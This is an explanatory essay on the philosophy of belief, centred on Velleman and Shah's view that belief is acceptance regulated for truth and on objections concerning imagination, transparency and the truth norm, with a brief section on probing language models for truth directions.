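# Regulation by evidence as the difference between belief and supposition

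## Belief, supposition and imagination as ways of taking something to be true

Belief, supposition and imagination are mental attitudes in which a person takes something to be true, and they can all have the same content. A driver who heard the traffic news believes that the bridge is closed. A transport planner supposes that the bridge is closed in order to work out where the traffic would go. A novelist imagines that the bridge is closed for a plot in which two people are stranded across the river. Only the driver's attitude is an opinion about the bridge. Since the content is the same, the attitudes must differ in some other way, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

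The American philosophers J. David Velleman and Nishi Shah give one well-known answer. They hold that people form, keep and drop beliefs in response to evidence, and that a belief is correct only if its content is true. If the radio reports that the bridge has reopened, the driver stops believing that it is closed. The planner has no reason to stop supposing that it is closed, because she was asking what a closure would do, and the novelist can go on writing. Researchers have lately also used this account to study language models, the programs behind chatbots. They have found what look like representations of truth inside these models and need some way to tell whether the representations resemble beliefs.

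### Attitudes and their direction of fit

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a state of mind directed at a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the schema "S A that P", where S is the person, A the attitude and P a sentence expressing the proposition. In the bridge example, P stays fixed while S and A vary.

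"Imagine" can mean forming a mental picture, but the imagining that contrasts with belief is the attitude of imagining that something is so, with or without images. The driver may picture the barriers across the road while believing that they are there, and the novelist may write the whole scene without picturing anything. Myers, in *Imaginative Beliefs*, separates the content of a mental state from its attitude and from its format, which may be sentence-like or image-like. Myers notes that a belief and a supposition can share both content and format and differ only in attitude.

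Philosophers commonly divide attitudes into cognitive and conative ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* lists believing, suspecting and expecting as cognitive, and desiring, wishing and hoping as conative. According to Shah and Velleman's *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005), one regards a proposition as true in a cognitive attitude, and as to be made true in a conative attitude. A resident who is tired of lorries and wants the bridge closed has a conative attitude to the same proposition that the driver believes.

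This contrast is usually called direction of fit. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, traces the idea to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and gives John Searle most of the credit for spreading it. A belief is like an inspector's report that contains the words "bridge closed", and a desire is like a council's order that contains the same words. If cars are still crossing, the report needs correcting, whereas someone needs to put out barriers to carry out the order.

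The definition so far depends on whether the attitude or the world is at fault when the two disagree. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) found a gap in it. If the planner supposes that the bridge is closed when it is open, neither her supposition nor the world is at fault, since she never undertook to match the facts and nothing required the bridge to be closed. The definition therefore gives supposition no direction of fit, although supposing is plainly more like expecting than like intending. The planner treats the closure as a settled condition of her problem and doesn't try to bring it about. So Velleman instead asked whether the person grasps the proposition as patterned after the world or as a pattern for the world to follow. On that test, supposing and imagining fall on the same side as belief, even if the state of affairs is unreal. The novelist, for example, regards the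 bridge as already closed in her story, although it is closed only there.

Not everyone takes this step. Myers reports that philosophers typically think of imagining, in the attitude sense, as having no direction of fit, and *The Aim of Belief*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fairly points out that Velleman's argument persuades only those who share his account of direction of fit. Someone who keeps the definition by fault can say that direction of fit already separates belief from supposition. But they then take for granted that a mismatch with the world is a fault in a belief and not in a supposition, which is what most needs explaining.

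Velleman calls what the cognitive attitudes share "acceptance". To accept a proposition is to regard it as true in any way, whether by believing, supposing or imagining it. But "regard as true" may not pick out a single shared feature, just as "keep" doesn't in "keep promises" and "keep bees". Velleman's evidence is that belief, supposition and imagination all contrast with desire in the same respect. That justifies grouping them, though it hardly proves that each contains an identical part.

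*Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a handout from a Harvard course on the norms of belief, carries a note that L. J. Cohen, Bas van Fraassen and Keith Lehrer all use "acceptance" quite differently. So do many writers on practical reasoning, who follow Bratman's *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992). Bratman's acceptance is something a person does in one context and may reasonably decline to do in another. A haulage manager might schedule Monday's lorries taking it as given that the bridge will be closed, because being wrong would be expensive, and tell a friend the same evening that it will probably be open. Bratman holds that this is neither belief nor mere supposition or pretence. In Velleman's vocabulary it would be one more kind of acceptance.

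### The slogan that beliefs aim at truth

Much of the modern discussion starts from Bernard Williams's claim that beliefs aim at truth. His 1973 essay *Deciding to believe* makes the claim about plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining, and sets religious and moral conviction aside. Williams meant three fairly modest things by it: we assess beliefs as true or false, to believe that p is to believe that p is true, and a person who says "I believe that p" is asserting p, though in a qualified way. The third point explains why "I believe the bridge is closed, but it isn't" sounds odd.

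Later philosophers wanted the slogan that belief aims at truth to name one feature that belief has and other attitudes lack, and Williams's three points do not supply one. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), another handout from the Harvard course, objects that a supposition can also be true or false, and that to imagine that the bridge is closed is to imagine that it is true that the bridge is closed. The point about assertion looks more like a consequence of belief's aiming at truth than an account of what the aiming is. Even as a consequence it is puzzling, since "she believes that p" also reports a belief but does not commit the speaker to any view about p.

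A false belief has something wrong with it, but a false supposition need not. In *Does belief have an aim?*, Owens (2003) gives the example of supposing that his house has an extension in order to work out how desirable the building would be. This exercise can succeed completely even though the house has no extension. Imagining can likewise succeed by being gratifying, revealing or merely distracting. A standard of truth therefore separates belief from supposition and imagination, but Owens points to guessing as a case that this standard alone does not separate from belief. A false guess fails as a guess, yet a quiz contestant who guesses that the bridge opened in 1932 need not believe it.

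### Two formulas that fail

Williams's remark can't be turned into a definition on which to believe p is to believe p true, because that definition fails on both of its two readings.

On one reading of "taking something to be true", the word "true" goes with the attitude verb, as in "she believes it true", and indicates only that the attitude has a proposition as its object. The phrase then fits nearly every attitude. A resident who wants a bridge closed wants it to be true that the bridge is closed, and someone who hopes for the closure hopes it is true that the bridge is closed.

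On the other reading, believing p involves a further belief that p is true. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* sets out the objection. If the two beliefs need separate representations in the mind, then to believe that the bridge is closed, the driver must also represent that "the bridge is closed" is true. To believe that, she must represent that it is true that it is true, and so on without end, but no mind can hold infinitely many representations. If the two beliefs do not need separate representations, there is no regress, but "believing p true" is only another name for believing p, and the formula is uninformative. Some philosophers add that a creature without the concept of truth could believe p but be unable to believe that p is true.

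The second formula is better: to believe p is to regard p as true. It makes truth part of the person's attitude rather than part of the proposition she believes, so the regress never starts. It also excludes desire, because the resident regards the closure as something to be made true. Reference works still use this formula. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nearly the same definition.

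Defining belief as regarding something as true works as a rough introduction to the word, but it is too broad as a definition. The planner and the novelist also regard the closure as true, the planner hypothetically and the novelist in imagination. The natural reply is that they don't regard it as *really* true. Velleman agrees, but answers that this concedes his point, because if there is a way of regarding something as really true, there are other ways of regarding it as true. The word "really" only labels the difference that a definition of belief was supposed to explain. So "regard as true" covers supposition and imagination as well as belief, unless it is read so narrowly that it just means "believe".

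Velleman also argues from inference. The driver believes that the bridge is closed, and that if it is closed the ring road will be jammed. These beliefs justify her in believing that the ring road will be jammed. The novelist imagines both things, and so regards both as true in the broad sense, but her imagining doesn't justify her in believing anything about the ring road, even though the logical relation between the propositions is the same. If regarding the premises as true were enough to justify believing the conclusion, the novelist would be justified in believing it too. Something in the driver's attitude beyond acceptance therefore makes it a reason for belief.

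### What belief is, and what the concept of belief contains

A claim that belief has some special tie to truth may concern belief itself or the concept of belief, and philosophers often fail to distinguish the two. The standard comparison is with water. Being H2O is part of what water is, but people used the concept of water competently for thousands of years before anyone knew any chemistry. Being unmarried, by contrast, is part of the concept of a bachelor, so someone who does not think of bachelors as unmarried has not understood the word.

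According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Railton, Ralph Wedgwood and Velleman (in his work up to 2000) treat the aim at truth as part of the nature of belief, so that a state without it would not be a belief. Paul Boghossian, Pascal Engel and Shah instead treat it as part of the concept of belief, so that nobody could think of a state as a belief without thinking of it as directed at truth. Neither claim obviously entails the other. Shah and Velleman's joint paper is about the concept, since its thesis concerns what a person does in conceiving of an attitude as a belief.

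Whether a claim is about the nature of belief or the concept of belief affects what could count as evidence. A claim about its nature is about the states themselves, including those of believers who have never thought about belief, so observing how those states behave can bear on it. A claim about the concept is about whoever classifies states as beliefs. Shah and Velleman allow that people form many beliefs without using the concept of belief, and in those cases the standard built into the concept need not control how the beliefs are formed. It follows from their view that a scientist who calls some state of an animal or a machine a belief is already holding that state to the standard of truth. An experiment could show how the state responds to evidence, but it could not detect the standard in the same way.

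### Truth inside a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The text it has received so far is its context. The network turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, then recomputes the list in each of many layers. These internal numbers are the model's activations. A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, so activations of different kinds may lie in different regions of that space. To test whether this holds for true and false statements, researchers run the model on statements whose truth value they know, record the activations, and fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the true statements from the false ones using only the activations. A common kind of probe computes w·a + b, where a is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and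 b is a constant, and classifies a statement as true when the result is above zero. If the probe also works on statements it was not fitted to, w gives a truth direction, which is a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate.

Such a result shows that something inside the model differs between true and false statements. Asking whether that difference marks belief raises the same problem as the driver, the planner and the novelist. "Rome is in Italy" doesn't help answer the question, because the statement is true, most people who write about Rome would assert it, and a system that merely played along with its context would have no reason to depart from it. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by checking whether the reading along the truth direction changes when they add new evidence or a pretence to the context.

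Williams had a different test for machines. He imagined a machine whose states could be true or false and could rest on evidence, but which had no will and so could not choose to assert what it did not hold. He was willing to say it had a kind of knowledge, but not that it had beliefs. By his standard, whether a language model has beliefs would depend on whether it can be insincere. Velleman's standard depends instead on what makes a state come and go, which an experimenter can investigate by changing the context.

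## Velleman's account of belief as acceptance regulated for truth

Velleman argues in *On the Aim of Belief* (2000) that to believe that p is to accept that p with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. Someone who supposes or imagines that p also accepts it, but without that aim. Velleman calls the aim constitutive of belief, meaning that it is part of what belief is.

### Acceptance as a disposition to act

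For Velleman, to accept that p, or regard p as true, is to be disposed to behave in ways that would satisfy one's desires, wishes or hopes if p were true. For example, a driver who believes that the bridge is closed and wants to get to work on time takes the tunnel, which would get her there on time if the bridge were closed.

Some philosophers define belief by this same disposition. On this motivational view, which O'Brien (2005) examines in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, a state is a belief if it disposes a person to act as the driver does, whatever its origin. Velleman rejects the view because he thinks supposing and imagining produce the same disposition. If they do, the disposition characterizes acceptance in general, and something else must distinguish belief.

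Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, reconstructs Velleman's argument that regulation for truth distinguishes belief from the other cognitive attitudes. Belief must differ from them either in what it makes people do or in how people form and keep it. If it makes people do nothing distinctive, the difference must be the second, and the best candidate is that truth-seeking mechanisms regulate beliefs but not suppositions or imaginings. The argument therefore depends on the claim that all these attitudes share a motivational role, which Velleman spends the largest part of his essay defending.

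### The elephant, the boss and the cage

Velleman's main case is a child pretending to be an elephant. She imagines that the chair beside her is a pail of water and her arm is a trunk. She wishes to drink, so she moves her arm towards the chair, which would get her the water if what she imagines were true. Her imagining and her wish together move her just as a belief and a desire would.

A defender of the motivational view will say that the child acts from her belief that elephants drink by lowering their trunks and her desire to behave like an elephant. Velleman finds this explanation "depressingly unchildlike", because it turns her into an impersonator who never enters the fiction. It also leaves no room for invention. On his account, an imaginative child imagines the stumpy legs and floppy ears and then waits to see what she is disposed to do, so she can come up with elephant behaviour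 that nobody has shown her. And if pretending required a firm grasp of the difference between fact and fiction, adults should be better at it than children, but they are usually worse.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich later proposed a subtler explanation in terms of belief and desire, which Van Leeuwen discusses. They hold that imagining takes place in a separate compartment of the mind, the "possible world box", and gives rise to beliefs about what would happen if the pretence were true. The child then wants to behave similarly to how she would if it were true. This allows for invention, since she can find out what an elephant would do next by imagining it.

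Van Leeuwen objects with the example of a game in which he pretends to be a student who shoots a professor over a bad grade, using a pen as the gun. On the Nichols and Stich account, he must believe that he would, or might, shoot someone over a bad grade, and he is sure he has never believed that. Nichols and Stich could reply that the belief is about the character in the game, but then the player has to want to behave like a character, which is close to the impersonation that Velleman complained about.

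Velleman's other cases mostly concern adults who are not playing a game:

- A man imagines that he is talking to his boss, wishes to tell him what he can do with his report, and says the words aloud.
- Someone who has made a mistake fantasises that his head is a balky machine, wishes to punish it, and smacks it.
- A wife unconsciously fantasises that a tablecloth is the sheet from her wedding night. She wishes to prove her husband's potency, so she arranges the cloth to show a stain.
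- A man hangs at a great height in a metal cage that he knows to be secure. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that such a man may still tremble. Velleman adds that he may cling to the bars, as he would if he believed he was about to fall.

Some of these examples are better evidence than others. Van Leeuwen suspects that the clinging is a reflex brought on by the sight of the ground far below, and the tablecloth will persuade only readers who accept the Freudian interpretation. The imagined boss is harder to explain away, because nobody utters a whole sentence by reflex and the man isn't trying to behave like someone who is talking to his boss.

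In most of these cases the imagining combines with a wish, whereas belief normally combines with desires. An opponent could therefore define the two attitudes separately, by saying that beliefs dispose people to satisfy their desires and imaginings dispose them to satisfy their wishes. Velleman answers that imagining sometimes combines with a desire, and belief with a wish. The man in the cage imagines falling and really desires not to fall, while somebody who buys a lottery ticket may merely wish to win. Velleman also asks what would make one pair belief and desire, and the other imagining and wishing. But as *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* points out, he must still explain why these exceptions are so rare. He also says very little about how desires differ from wishes, and his opponent may take that difference for granted if he may.

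### Whether belief and imagining really move people alike

O'Brien agrees with Velleman that the child acts on what she imagines and is not trying to produce a convincing imitation of an elephant, but denies that imagining moves the child as belief would. A child can daydream about wandering the plains of Africa as an elephant without moving, so the child who plays must also want to act out what she imagines. She must then let her arm stand for the trunk and the chair for the pail, which requires her to believe that she has an arm and that there is a chair within reach.

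Beliefs, like imaginings, depend on further beliefs to produce action. The driver's belief that the bridge is closed leads her to take the tunnel only because she also believes that the tunnel is open. But the driver needs only more beliefs, whereas the child's imaginings can't lead her to act without attitudes of a different kind.

Velleman might reply that the imagining is already about the real world, since the child imagines of her own arm that it is a trunk. O'Brien asks which belief this should be compared with. If she came to believe that she was an elephant, she says, she would probably look for ways to resign from her job, break the news to her family and buy a new bed, but imagining it gives her no urge to do any of this. She also doubts that the child regards any proposition as true, since nothing could be both an arm and a trunk. Imagining one's arm as a trunk seems to her more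 like seeing a cloud as a camel.

O'Brien traces the problem to the phrase "behave as if p were true", which covers both what people do when they take p to be actually true and what they do when they are only playing along. So even if belief and imagining both fit the phrase, they need not share a motivational role. She still does not endorse the motivational view, because states more primitive than belief might steer behaviour equally well in a creature that regards nothing as true and is not subject to norms of rationality in the way a believer is.

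The philosopher Gideon Rosen raised a simpler worry, recorded in *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief*. When adults imagine that there is a bear on the table, they don't run, even though they strongly want not to be eaten. Similarly, scientists who conjecture that a hypothesis is true test it rather than act as if it were true.

Velleman replies that the adults also believe there is no bear, and that this belief cancels the effect of imagining one and keeps them in their seats. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the belief overrides the imagining. On his account, beliefs and imaginings have the same dispositions and differ only in what regulates them. While the adults sit there, they aren't reconsidering whether to believe in the bear or imagine it, so the difference in regulation has no obvious bearing on what they do.

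Van Leeuwen makes the same point with an example. Josh's uncle had two houses, a large one by the sea and a small one inland in a district full of rats, and a letter tells Josh which one he has inherited. Whichever house he gets, he vividly imagines having inherited the other, so what he believes in one version of the story he imagines in the other. If believing and imagining had the same effects on behaviour, he would behave the same way in both versions. But he looks for deals on grills and surfboards if he inherits the beach house, and for an exterminator if he inherits the inland one.

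"Motivational role" could therefore mean two things in Velleman's argument. If it means all the characteristic effects of an attitude on behaviour, the story of Josh shows that belief and imagining have different roles. It could instead mean only the general pattern of acting in ways that would satisfy one's desires if what one believes or imagines were true. Imagining does sometimes fit that pattern, but the two attitudes could share it and still differ in other effects on behaviour, so Velleman could not conclude that only regulation separates them. *Is Self-Deception Pretense?* makes the same criticism.

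This criticism defeats Velleman's argument by elimination but does not refute his definition of belief. Van Leeuwen prefers to distinguish the attitudes by their practical function, but he suspects that some version of the claim about truth is correct. He thinks mental states could hardly have content if belief formation did not track the truth to some degree. The definition now has to be judged by how well it classifies particular cases.

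### Two ways of aiming at the truth

The aim of accepting only truths can be a person's own intention. The driver hears a rumour about the bridge, wants to get the matter right, and checks the traffic map before making up her mind. Her intention to accept the rumour only if it is true then regulates whether she accepts it. Velleman calls this the personal level.

The same aim can belong to a part of the mind, at the sub-personal level. Natural selection, education or both may have shaped a cognitive system to make a person accept a proposition only if it is true. When this system regulates what she accepts, she has a belief in Velleman's sense, even if she has no such intention herself. The system has this aim in the way that a thermostat has the purpose of keeping a room at a steady temperature.

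Velleman needs the sub-personal level because people form the great majority of their beliefs automatically, and an account that required an intention would leave those beliefs out. When the driver sees barriers across the road, she believes they are there before she could form any plan about what to accept. Shah and Velleman give perception as their example of a process that involves no goals or intentions on the person's part.

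Intentions may not govern even the beliefs people reach by careful thought, because people intend actions, and accepting a proposition may not be an action. Shah and Velleman address this problem by distinguishing judgment from belief. A judgment is a mental act of affirming a proposition, and like other acts it can literally have an aim. A belief is the lasting state that a judgment usually leaves behind. The driver who checks the map intends to affirm the rumour only if it is true, and her belief results from the judgment she makes.

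Owens thinks that belief is unlike the things people do with an aim. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, someone who guesses tries to get the answer right, but she can weigh that aim against others and decide when to stop thinking and guess. She can do neither with belief. The offer of a large reward for believing that today is not sunny gives her a reason to try to acquire the belief, but it carries no weight when she considers whether today is sunny. She also does not choose when she becomes convinced.

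Some defenders of the view that belief aims at truth reply that people can weigh this aim against others after all. Shah and Velleman say that we control guesses and beliefs differently because a guess is an act and a belief is a state. Owens's objection is strongest against the idea that believers pursue truth as a goal, and much weaker against the sub-personal version, since nobody expects a perceptual system to weigh rewards or choose when to finish.

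### Why truth and not knowledge or success

A similar account could give belief an aim other than truth. Velleman rejects such alternatives by asking which beliefs are correct. If someone believes, because of a dream, that a bridge is closed, and it is closed, her belief is correct but isn't knowledge. It would therefore miss its aim if belief aimed at knowledge. An aim more demanding than truth can't explain why an unjustified true belief is correct.

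An aim of practical success has the opposite defect, because a mistaken belief can achieve it. Suppose that a commuter wrongly believes that the bridge is closed, takes the tunnel, and so avoids a pile-up on the bridge. An aim of fitting the evidence has the same defect. If a normally reliable radio station announces the closure by mistake, a listener's belief that the bridge is closed fits all her evidence but is false. On Velleman's view, evidence matters to belief as a guide to truth, so a belief can fit the evidence and still fail.

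These arguments assume that the aim of belief determines when a belief is correct. Velleman later gave up that assumption and treated the standard of correctness as independent of how people regulate their beliefs. Without the assumption, a dreamer's correct belief and a commuter's incorrect one are no longer evidence of what belief aims at, though they could still show what standard people apply to belief.

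### Rosen's counterexamples

Rosen also tested the definition itself. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* reports two of his cases in which an attitude seems to meet the definition without being a belief.

In one apparent counterexample to Velleman's account, a history teacher tells a pupil to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The pupil intends to imagine only what really happened, and this intention controls what she imagines. She therefore seems to accept propositions with the aim of accepting only true ones, yet her imagining is not a belief. One could reply that she is only forming mental images, which are not a kind of acceptance. But she can also imagine *that* the Prussians arrived late in the day, with or without picturing it, and Velleman counts this sort of imagining as acceptance.

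A better reply is that the pupil's imagining follows the truth only through her beliefs. She imagines the Prussians arriving late because she believes that they did, and if she came across a better source she would change her belief first. Shah and Velleman similarly say that knowledge is regulated for truth only because it involves belief. But applying this reply to the pupil requires adding a condition to the definition, which currently requires only that the aim regulate the acceptance, whether directly or through her beliefs.

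Visual appearances are the other case. Natural selection has shaped the visual system so that things mostly look the way they are, but it can look to someone as if p without her believing that p. In a familiar illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to a person who has measured them. Velleman could reply that a person to whom things look a certain way doesn't thereby regard anything as true. His own definition of acceptance makes that reply awkward, because people may duck when a ball flies towards them on a cinema screen. If clinging to the bars shows that the man in the cage accepts that he is falling, ducking seems to show that the viewer accepts that a ball is coming.

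The illusion suggests another solution. Measuring the lines changes what the person believes about them but not how they look. The appearance comes from a system designed to deliver truths, but it does not respond to all the evidence the person has. Visual appearances therefore count as regulated for truth if regulation only requires the right sort of design. If regulation requires that evidence can change the attitude, this appearance is correctly excluded. Velleman does not distinguish these two ideas when he talks of systems designed to keep acceptances true.

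Rosen's remaining cases seem to be beliefs that do not aim at truth. He imagines a world that came into existence fifteen years ago with its inhabitants already in place. Fifteen years is long enough for their thoughts to be about things around them, but too short for natural selection to have changed them much. Rosen thinks they plainly form beliefs, although nothing designed their minds to reach the truth.

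Velleman could deny that these people have beliefs, but that is hard to accept, since they look at barriers, conclude that a bridge is closed and change their minds when it opens, just as other people do. A more plausible answer is that his definition allows a cognitive system to get its design from education. The inhabitants have been making mistakes and learning from them over the same fifteen years in which their thoughts came to be about the world. If that counts as education, their cognitive systems have the required kind of history, though a short one.

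The last objection is that some of the mechanisms that form beliefs are biased. Evolution or upbringing may have given people a tendency to see predators where there are none, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed predator, or a tendency to overestimate their own popularity. These mechanisms lead away from the truth, yet they produce ordinary beliefs. Velleman replies that a belief can be subject to mechanisms that tend to make it false, as long as other mechanisms also regulate it for truth. People who overrate their popularity do respond, however imperfectly, to signs that others are avoiding them.

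*Is Self-Deception Pretense?* quotes Velleman's general account of error, which describes faulty beliefs as ones whose regulation failed to produce the cognitions "it was designed to produce". The paper also cites his footnote about a person who thinks he is Napoleon. Velleman allows there that truth-directed mechanisms might still control the thought while something diverts them from their goal. In that case, the person would have given himself a false belief.

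The reply to the problem of biased mechanisms weakens the definition so that a truth-seeking system now only has to partially regulate whether a person accepts the proposition. *The Ethics of False Belief* objects that such modest versions are weakly compatible with beliefs that lead away from the truth, but make them look like incidental or harmful features of the mind. It argues that these beliefs play a distinctive role in explaining what people do.

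Requiring only partial regulation also makes it easier for other attitudes to count as beliefs. A novelist may keep the streets in her story as they are in the real town but move the river to suit the plot. Evidence about the town then partly regulates what she imagines, but she doesn't believe that the river runs where she has put it. Shah and Velleman still require only that belief be regulated for truth "at least in some sense and to some extent", which doesn't settle how much influence evidence must have for an acceptance to count as a belief.

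## Transparency and the claim that belief is correct only if true

When a person considers whether to believe something, she considers whether it is true. Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, used this fact to argue that regulation by evidence is only part of what sets belief apart. Suppose a neighbour tells the driver that the bridge is closed, and she wonders whether to believe him. She will think about whether he has been near the river this morning and whether the traffic is unusually heavy, because these bear on whether the bridge is closed. Once she has decided whether it is closed, she has nothing left to decide about whether to believe him.

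The truth of a claim doesn't settle whether to suppose or imagine it in the way that it settles whether to believe it. For example, a planner can suppose that a bridge is closed even if she knows that it is open.

Shah and Velleman call the question whether to believe that p transparent because it "inevitably gives way" to the question whether p. It gives way because the answer to the second question determines the answer to the first. The question whether to suppose or imagine that p is not transparent in this sense.

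### What transparency excludes

Shah emphasises that no inference connects the two questions. If truth were an optional goal for the driver, she would need a further premise, that it is good to believe the truth about the bridge, to get from concluding that the bridge is closed to concluding that she should believe it. People don't need this premise. According to *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), a third handout from the Harvard course, Shah regards this as part of the nature of deliberating about what to believe rather than a quirk of human psychology.

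Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is a good bet. Wald (2015) points out in *Transparency and Reasons for Belief* that accepting this argument isn't enough to make anyone believe, which is why Pascal also recommended ways of acquiring the belief. A person might go to church, take communion and study the Bible in the hope of coming to think that God exists. Imagining doesn't require such indirect steps, since someone can imagine that she has won an award just because the thought is pleasant.

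People can still think about the benefits of a belief. Steglich-Petersen (2013), in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, notes that he can easily persuade himself that he would be better off believing in life after death, but he can't form the belief directly on that ground. The considerations that move people to believe also don't have to be good evidence. Someone who sees a crucifix in a piece of toast may take it as a sign that God exists and believe accordingly. Steglich-Petersen therefore restates transparency as a limit on conscious decisions: a person can consciously decide whether to believe that p, in a way that leads directly to a belief, only on the basis of considerations she takes to be relevant to whether p is true.

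A person's wishes can still influence her beliefs without her noticing. Wald cites psychological studies of motivated reasoning in which people with an incentive to reach a particular conclusion were more likely to reach it. They did so by spending longer on the evidence that supported it and searching their memories longer for favourable examples. The incentive affected which evidence they considered, but they didn't treat the incentive itself as a reason for the conclusion.

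Some philosophers, including Conor McHugh, deny that deliberation is always transparent. In *Explaining Doxastic Transparency*, Sullivan-Bissett (2017) replies that in the supposed exceptions, practical considerations only change how much evidence a person requires before believing something. A driver taking a patient to hospital might want better evidence that the bridge is open than a driver going to a picnic would. But the patient's condition isn't evidence about the bridge, and the driver doesn't treat it as evidence.

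### "Do I believe that p?" and Moore's paradox

Philosophers also use "transparency" for a point about self-knowledge associated with Gareth Evans and Richard Moran. If somebody asks the driver whether she believes that the bridge is closed, she will usually think about the bridge, not her own mind. She is answering a factual question about herself, whereas a person who asks whether to believe the neighbour is deciding what to believe.

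Shah and Velleman point out that "Do I believe that p?" is ambiguous in the same way as "Do you intend to vote?" A person who has never thought about the election can decide on the spot and truthfully answer "yes" if the question is about her intention as of her answer, but not if it is about what she intended before anyone asked. Similarly, if the driver wants to know what she *already* believes, she can ask herself whether the bridge is closed and notice her first response. She must not start reasoning, because that might change the belief she is trying to discover. If she wants to know what she *now* believes, she may reason about the bridge and form a belief in the process.

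Neither method always works. Shah and Velleman describe someone who reasons her way to the conclusion that her plane is not going to crash and finds that she still believes it will. She has made a judgment but has not formed the lasting belief that usually follows one. An irrational phobia has had more influence on what she believes than her reasoning has.

This passenger could think, "The plane will be safe, but I don't believe it." Thoughts of this form give rise to G. E. Moore's paradox. Both halves of the sentence can be true together, yet it sounds absurd for anyone to assert it about herself. On Shah and Velleman's explanation, the first half expresses her judgment, and the second reports that she has failed to form the corresponding belief. She could think this, but it would be irrational, because she made the judgment in order to settle what she believed.

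"I believe that the plane will crash, but it won't" sounds odd because we expect a person's judgment about whether the plane will crash to settle what they believe. We don't expect it to settle what they imagine, so there is nothing odd about "I am imagining that the plane will crash, but it won't." Yet a passenger can go on believing that the plane will crash despite reasoning and evidence against it, which is awkward for anyone who defines belief by its response to evidence.

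### The teleologist's dilemma

A teleologist about belief, such as Velleman in his essay of 2000, holds that a belief is an acceptance that an intention or a cognitive system regulates for truth. Shah argued that such a view can't explain transparency while allowing for wishful belief. The argument depends on two ways of understanding regulation. Under strong regulation, only evidence influences the attitude. Under weak regulation, evidence is one influence among others. As Shah and Velleman set it out, the argument runs as follows:

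1. When people deliberate about whether to believe that p, they treat only the question whether p is true as relevant.
2. Some beliefs are partly the result of wishful thinking or other influences that have nothing to do with evidence.
3. An account of belief should explain the first fact and allow for the second.
4. If belief requires strong regulation, a person can expect her deliberation to produce a belief only if she lets nothing but evidence count. This would explain transparency, but an attitude that owes anything to a wish would not be a belief.
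5. If belief requires only weak regulation, wishful beliefs are possible. But a person could then count both the evidence and her own interests in deliberation, and the result could still be a belief. Weak regulation therefore doesn't explain why she considers only the evidence.
6. So no single degree of regulation accounts for both facts.

*Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* argues that it is implausible that every wishful belief comes from a malfunction in a system designed to respond only to evidence. A teleologist who insists on strong regulation might claim this, but Steglich-Petersen doubts it because evolution may have built in some biases because they are useful.

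Another option is to require strong regulation during deliberation and weak regulation elsewhere. But according to the handout, there is little reason to accept this beyond avoiding the dilemma, and wishes influence people during deliberation too, as long as the influence goes unnoticed.

Even strong regulation may explain less than is granted in the fourth step. According to the handout, Shah thinks it isn't enough to explain transparency. One difficulty is that someone who wanted a belief, and knew that only evidence could produce one, would have a practical reason to look at the evidence. She would then be working out a means to an end, and Shah says ordinary deliberation doesn't involve that kind of inference.

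### Adding a truth norm to the concept of belief

Shah and Velleman accept that belief requires only weak regulation, and explain transparency by another part of the concept of belief, the truth norm, on which a belief is correct if and only if it is true. On their account, someone who thinks of an attitude as a belief thinks of it as an acceptance regulated for truth to some extent, and also applies this norm to it. The norm is independent of regulation, because facts about what controls an attitude do not determine how the attitude ought to turn out.

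When the driver asks whether to believe her neighbour, she thinks of the attitude she might form as a belief, and so she already holds it to the norm of truth. Shah and Velleman define deliberation as reasoning that aims at a result which meets the norms for results of that kind. To meet the norm of truth, she has to find out whether the bridge is closed. They add that nobody can really apply a norm to an attitude while trying to make it fit only some competing norm. The planner does not apply the norm of truth when she asks whether to suppose that the bridge is closed, so she can decide by what would be useful.

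Wishful belief remains possible because the norm need not control beliefs that people form without using the concept of belief, such as a father's belief that his daughter is a gifted pianist. Toddlers and animals can have beliefs too, although they can't think of their attitudes as beliefs.

Shah and Velleman argue that the concept of belief could not include a standard of good reasoning instead of truth, because good methods vary with the subject. People establish Pythagoras's theorem by proof, use induction to predict that the sun will rise, and accept a diagnosis based on medical tests. These methods are alike in helping people find out what is true, so a standard that left out truth would not give a single concept of belief.

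### Hypotheses, fantasies and the expressivist reading

The word "correct" implies that a belief ought to be true, which raises the question of what kind of fact this is. Shah and Velleman give an expressivist answer. In ethics, expressivists hold that calling an action wrong expresses an attitude towards it, such as disapproval, rather than describing a property of it. Similarly, for Shah and Velleman, applying the truth norm to one's own acceptance means being disposed to keep or drop the acceptance according to whether it is true, and applying it to someone else's means being disposed to approve of or criticise the acceptance on that basis.

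Shah and Velleman support this reading with cases in which the facts seem to leave it open whether an attitude is a belief. In one, a philosopher has long regarded a colleague as an adversary. His view has survived some opportunities to disprove it, so it may count as regulated for truth, but it also motivates him in his work. Shah and Velleman think that no further fact could settle whether the view is a belief or a useful fantasy, and that the philosopher has to decide whether to hold it to the standard of truth.

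This case is weaker evidence for expressivism than they suggest. A man with thinning hair may be a borderline case of baldness, but nobody concludes that calling him bald applies a norm. The philosopher's attitude might likewise be a borderline case because "regulated to some extent" is vague.

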